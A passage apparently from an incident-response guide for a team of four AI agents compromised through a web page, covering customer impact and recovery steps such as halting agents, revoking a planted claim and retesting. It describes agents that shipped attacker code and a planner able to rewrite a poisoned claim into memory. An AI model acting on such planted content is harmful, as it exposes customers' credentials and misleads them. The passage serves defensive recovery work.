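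Some effects are outside the team's control. Customers who installed the release have run the attacker's code, and the owner can only warn them and supply a replacement. If the code copied passwords or keys, changing them will prevent further use, but the attacker keeps anything already taken with the old ones. Customers may also have made decisions based on the agents' messages.

The owner should stop all four agents before revoking anything, since a planner that still has the claim in its context could write it back into a clean store. The owner then carries out the revocation, rebuilds the machine, issues new credentials and starts fresh sessions. Before the team returns to work, the owner reruns the marker test with blocking switched on and the original web page among the test cases.
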